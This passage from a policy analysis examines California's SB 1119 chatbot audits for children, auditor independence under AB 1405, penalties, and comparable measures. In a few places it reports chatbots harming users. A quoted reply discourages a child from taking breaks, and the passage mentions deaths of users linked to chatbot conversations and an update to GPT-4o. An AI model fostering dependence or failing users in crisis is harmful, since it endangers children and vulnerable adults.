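A "substantial modification" is an update that materially changes what the chatbot does or how well it does it. The company is the first to judge whether an update qualifies. OpenAI wrongly expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle, and a company that made the same mistake in 2028 might conclude that it needed no new assessment.

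Outsiders will at least have firmer rules to test against. By default, a child's chatbot must not carry memories from one conversation to the next or send push notifications, and it must stop after one hour of continuous use or two hours in a day. Only a parent can change these settings. A tester could use one properly registered account and a clock to show that a time limit had failed.

Other rules are harder to enforce from outside. The law lists 14 things a chatbot should not do with a child, such as expressing romantic interest, discouraging breaks or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, but it requires companies only to take "reasonable measures" to prevent them. The reply in NPR's report, "You don't have to stop talking to me", seems to be the kind this rule is meant to prevent, but one such reply would not prove that the company's measures were unreasonable. To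 show that, someone would need to know what the company had tried and what its own tests had found.

### Who audits, and what the auditor may see

Companies that already offer a chatbot to children must have their first audit by 1 January 2029, 18 months after the main duties begin. They must then have an audit every two years, and also before any substantial modification that their own risk assessment shows would increase the risk to children. One audit can cover several similar chatbots.

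Until 2032, companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue need no audit. This exemption saves start-ups a large bill, but it probably also covers Character.AI and most other makers of dedicated companion apps. More than 100 such apps are in active use worldwide, according to one estimate in the California Legislature's analysis. The first audits may therefore cover products such as ChatGPT but miss most dedicated companion apps.

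The company chooses the auditor and pays it directly, not through a pooled fund. The company must provide "all documentation reasonably necessary" for the audit, but it may require the auditor to read the documents on company premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The law does not mention access to the model, to staff or to users' conversations. An auditor and a company could disagree about whether some conversations are necessary documentation.

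The audit mainly checks procedures. The auditor's report must describe the company's policies, how far the company followed them, and the tests the company ran on its safeguards, but the auditor does not have to run any tests. Suppose ChatGPT's crisis protocol worked as written but missed 30 per cent of suicidal messages. A thorough auditor would ask for the miss rate, but an auditor could meet the law's requirements by confirming only that the protocol existed, that staff had tested it and that the company had kept the records.

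The rules on independence come mostly from another law, AB 1405. SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section, and the second applies if AB 1405 takes effect by 1 January 2027. It almost certainly will, because Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September and California laws normally take effect the following January. The second version drops the first version's requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury.

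According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with state law will have to join a public register from 2029. A registered auditor may not audit its own work or have a business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Accenture would have trouble meeting the second condition at Anthropic, given their joint business. Individuals who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months cannot work on its audit, and those who do work on it may not seek a job there during the audit. They can accept one the day after it ends, because legislators removed a 12-month waiting period from an earlier draft. Licensed accountants can follow their own professional rules instead.

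AB 1405 improves the reports in one respect, by requiring the auditor to state what it did not assess and where it lacked evidence or access, much as Apollo Research may do at OpenAI.

The first audits are due by 1 January 2029, so auditors will do much of the work in 2028, but the state has until that same day to open the register. AB 1405's detailed rules apply to registered auditors, and the operative version of SB 1119 has none of its own beyond a definition that calls for an "independent third-party auditor". Unless the state opens the register early, the first audits could take place with only that definition governing auditors.

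### Who receives the report

| Document | Who writes it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The company | The company, and the auditor as far as the audit requires |
| Full audit report | The auditor | The company, and the Attorney General on request and "for cause" |
| Summary for the Attorney General | The company | The Attorney General, within 30 business days |
| Public summary | The company | Everyone, within 90 days |
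| Child safety policy | The company | Everyone |

The Attorney General needs a reason to request a full report. The company may redact trade secrets and private details, but it must explain what it withheld. The Attorney General must keep the report confidential, though prosecutors can use it to enforce the law.

A company officer must attest that the summary for the Attorney General is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. METR's comparison of Anthropic's public and private risk reports showed that an accurate statement can still leave readers with the wrong impression. The public version of an audit summary needs even less detail, because the law requires only a "high-level" account of the results. The confidentiality clause mentions the full report but not the summaries, so a journalist might be able to obtain the fuller summary under California's public-records law.

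### Penalties

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If time limits failed for 10,000 children through negligence, the company could owe up to $50 million. It is less clear how a court would count the children affected by a missing audit. If 200,000 Californian children used the chatbot, the court could count all of them, for a negligence penalty of up to $1 billion, or it could count none of them.

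Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can sue over failures of safeguards such as the crisis protocol or the default settings. Only prosecutors can take action against a company for skipping its audit or publishing a misleading summary, and they may have trouble spotting a misleading summary unless they already have cause to request the audit report.

### Other laws and voluntary promises

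California's other new law on outside checks, SB 813, is voluntary for AI companies. By 2028 the state must publish criteria for independent verification organisations (IVOs), expert bodies that assess the risks of AI systems, but no company has to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote the law, calls it a "first-in-the-nation framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, though CIO Dive points out that businesses could already seek independent testing.

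SB 813 gives companies a reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from a chatbot, the court can consider that the company had an audit that followed the state's standards, although the audit doesn't settle the case. The company may pay the independent verification organization (IVO) that assesses it at market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. IVOs must report their methods and funding to the state each year, but not their findings.

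| Measure | Binding on AI companies? | What outsiders do | Which harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1119 | Yes | Audit the safeguards for children | Consumer harm, to under-18s only |
| California SB 243 | Yes | Read yearly counts of crisis referrals | Consumer harm |
| California AB 1405 | No, it binds auditors | Register and follow rules on independence | Whatever the law behind the audit covers |
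| California SB 813 | Voluntary | Assess systems if a company hires them | Any risk, including consumer harm |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Yes, for the largest developers | Read the developer's published safety framework | Catastrophic risk |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but one way to comply with binding duties | Test the most capable models | Mainly catastrophic risk |
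| White House Accord | Voluntary | Audit six companies | Depends on standards due in January 2027 |

The EU's code supplements the AI Act, which makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Companies that sign the code agree to use independent outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. The risks the code singles out are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. The code mainly covers manipulation aimed at large populations or people who make important decisions, rather than a chatbot's influence on a lonely user. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, while Meta refused.

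Reuters reports that the White House Accord of 29 September 2026 gives six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so a company could hire an auditor before anyone has settled what the auditor should check. Those standards could include protections for users, but a company that broke its promise would still not be breaking the law.

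### What the laws leave out

Adults are the largest omission. The attorneys general's letter cites the deaths of people aged 35 and 76, and of an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her and then himself. SB 1119's audits cover only children, and no measure in the table requires an outside audit of how a chatbot treats adults who are suicidal or losing touch with reality.

Under California's laws, researchers whom the company has not hired have no right to data or early versions, and no safe harbour from account suspension or legal action. A university team that wants non-public data about ChatGPT would do better in Europe, where it can at least apply for it under the Digital Services Act.

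SB 1119 requires companies to provide a way for anyone to report a danger to children, and the Attorney General must set up a separate channel for consumer complaints by 2028. Testers could send their findings to either. However, the law sets no deadline for companies to reply, so reports to them could go unanswered, as most of CCDH's did. A complaint to the Attorney General may be more useful, because good test results could provide the "cause" needed to demand a full audit report.

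Chat logs remain almost entirely closed to outsiders, with an exception for families. When a company learns that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years in an exportable form. Parents can request their child's data under California's privacy law and could then share it with researchers, as some users did with Moore and colleagues. Researchers could learn from these logs what went wrong in the worst cases, but not how common such cases are.

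The law could have required auditors to label a random sample of conversations and publish the chatbot's miss rate, and the company would not have had to release any messages.

### The industry's objections

Businesses argued that even the existing duties go too far. A July 2026 committee analysis for the California Assembly records their main complaints. A coalition led by CalChamber called the rules too prescriptive and burdensome. TechNet, another trade group, objected that they overlapped with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network said they would cost start-ups disproportionately. Legislators at least partly met the last two objections by repealing SB 243's separate rules for minors and exempting smaller companies from audits until 2032. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego, by contrast, told the California Assembly that the companion bill, AB 2023, did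 not go far enough to protect children.

CalChamber's better argument against AB 1405 is that nobody has objective standards for judging AI auditors. According to Citizen Portal, CalChamber representative Laura Bennett told a hearing on the bill that this made a register of auditors "premature". She warned that it would lead to audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust". The head of the Transparency Coalition urged the committee to pass the bill, comparing AI audits with those of company accounts and saying that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements".

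The comparison with accounting partly supports Bennett. Financial auditors apply detailed rules that took decades to develop, and two competent accountants should reach similar figures for the same company's debts. Clinicians, by contrast, often disagree about whether a chatbot's reply was harmful. AB 1405 implicitly allows for this difficulty by requiring auditors to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

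But much of SB 1119 doesn't depend on those standards. Auditors can use existing methods to check whether the two-hour limit works, whether memory is off by default and whether parents receive alerts. Legislators could have required tests of these features straight away and left judgements about flattery or emotional dependence until the methods improved. Waiting for perfect standards would also slow their development, because auditors learn which methods work partly by using them.

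Companies also want audits to stay confidential, and the Legislature agreed, stating in SB 1119 that limiting public access is necessary "to protect proprietary information". That justifies withholding a filter's design or the messages that defeat it, but it is a poor reason to withhold the whole report. The law already lets companies remove trade secrets from the Attorney General's copy, and the Legislature could have required them to publish that version.

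A costly audit might also lead some companies to exclude teenagers, because companies that exclude children don't have to be audited. Newsom had vetoed AB 1064 partly to avoid that. Some teenagers would then lose a useful product, and others would borrow an adult's phone and get a chatbot with no protections for children. This is a reason to keep audits affordable, but hardly a reason to withhold the results of an audit the company has already paid for.

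The federal government may also challenge all these duties. The Trump administration wants a single national approach to AI and, as The Star reports, has sought to stop states from regulating it. If the administration succeeds before 2029, California's first compulsory chatbot audits may never take place.
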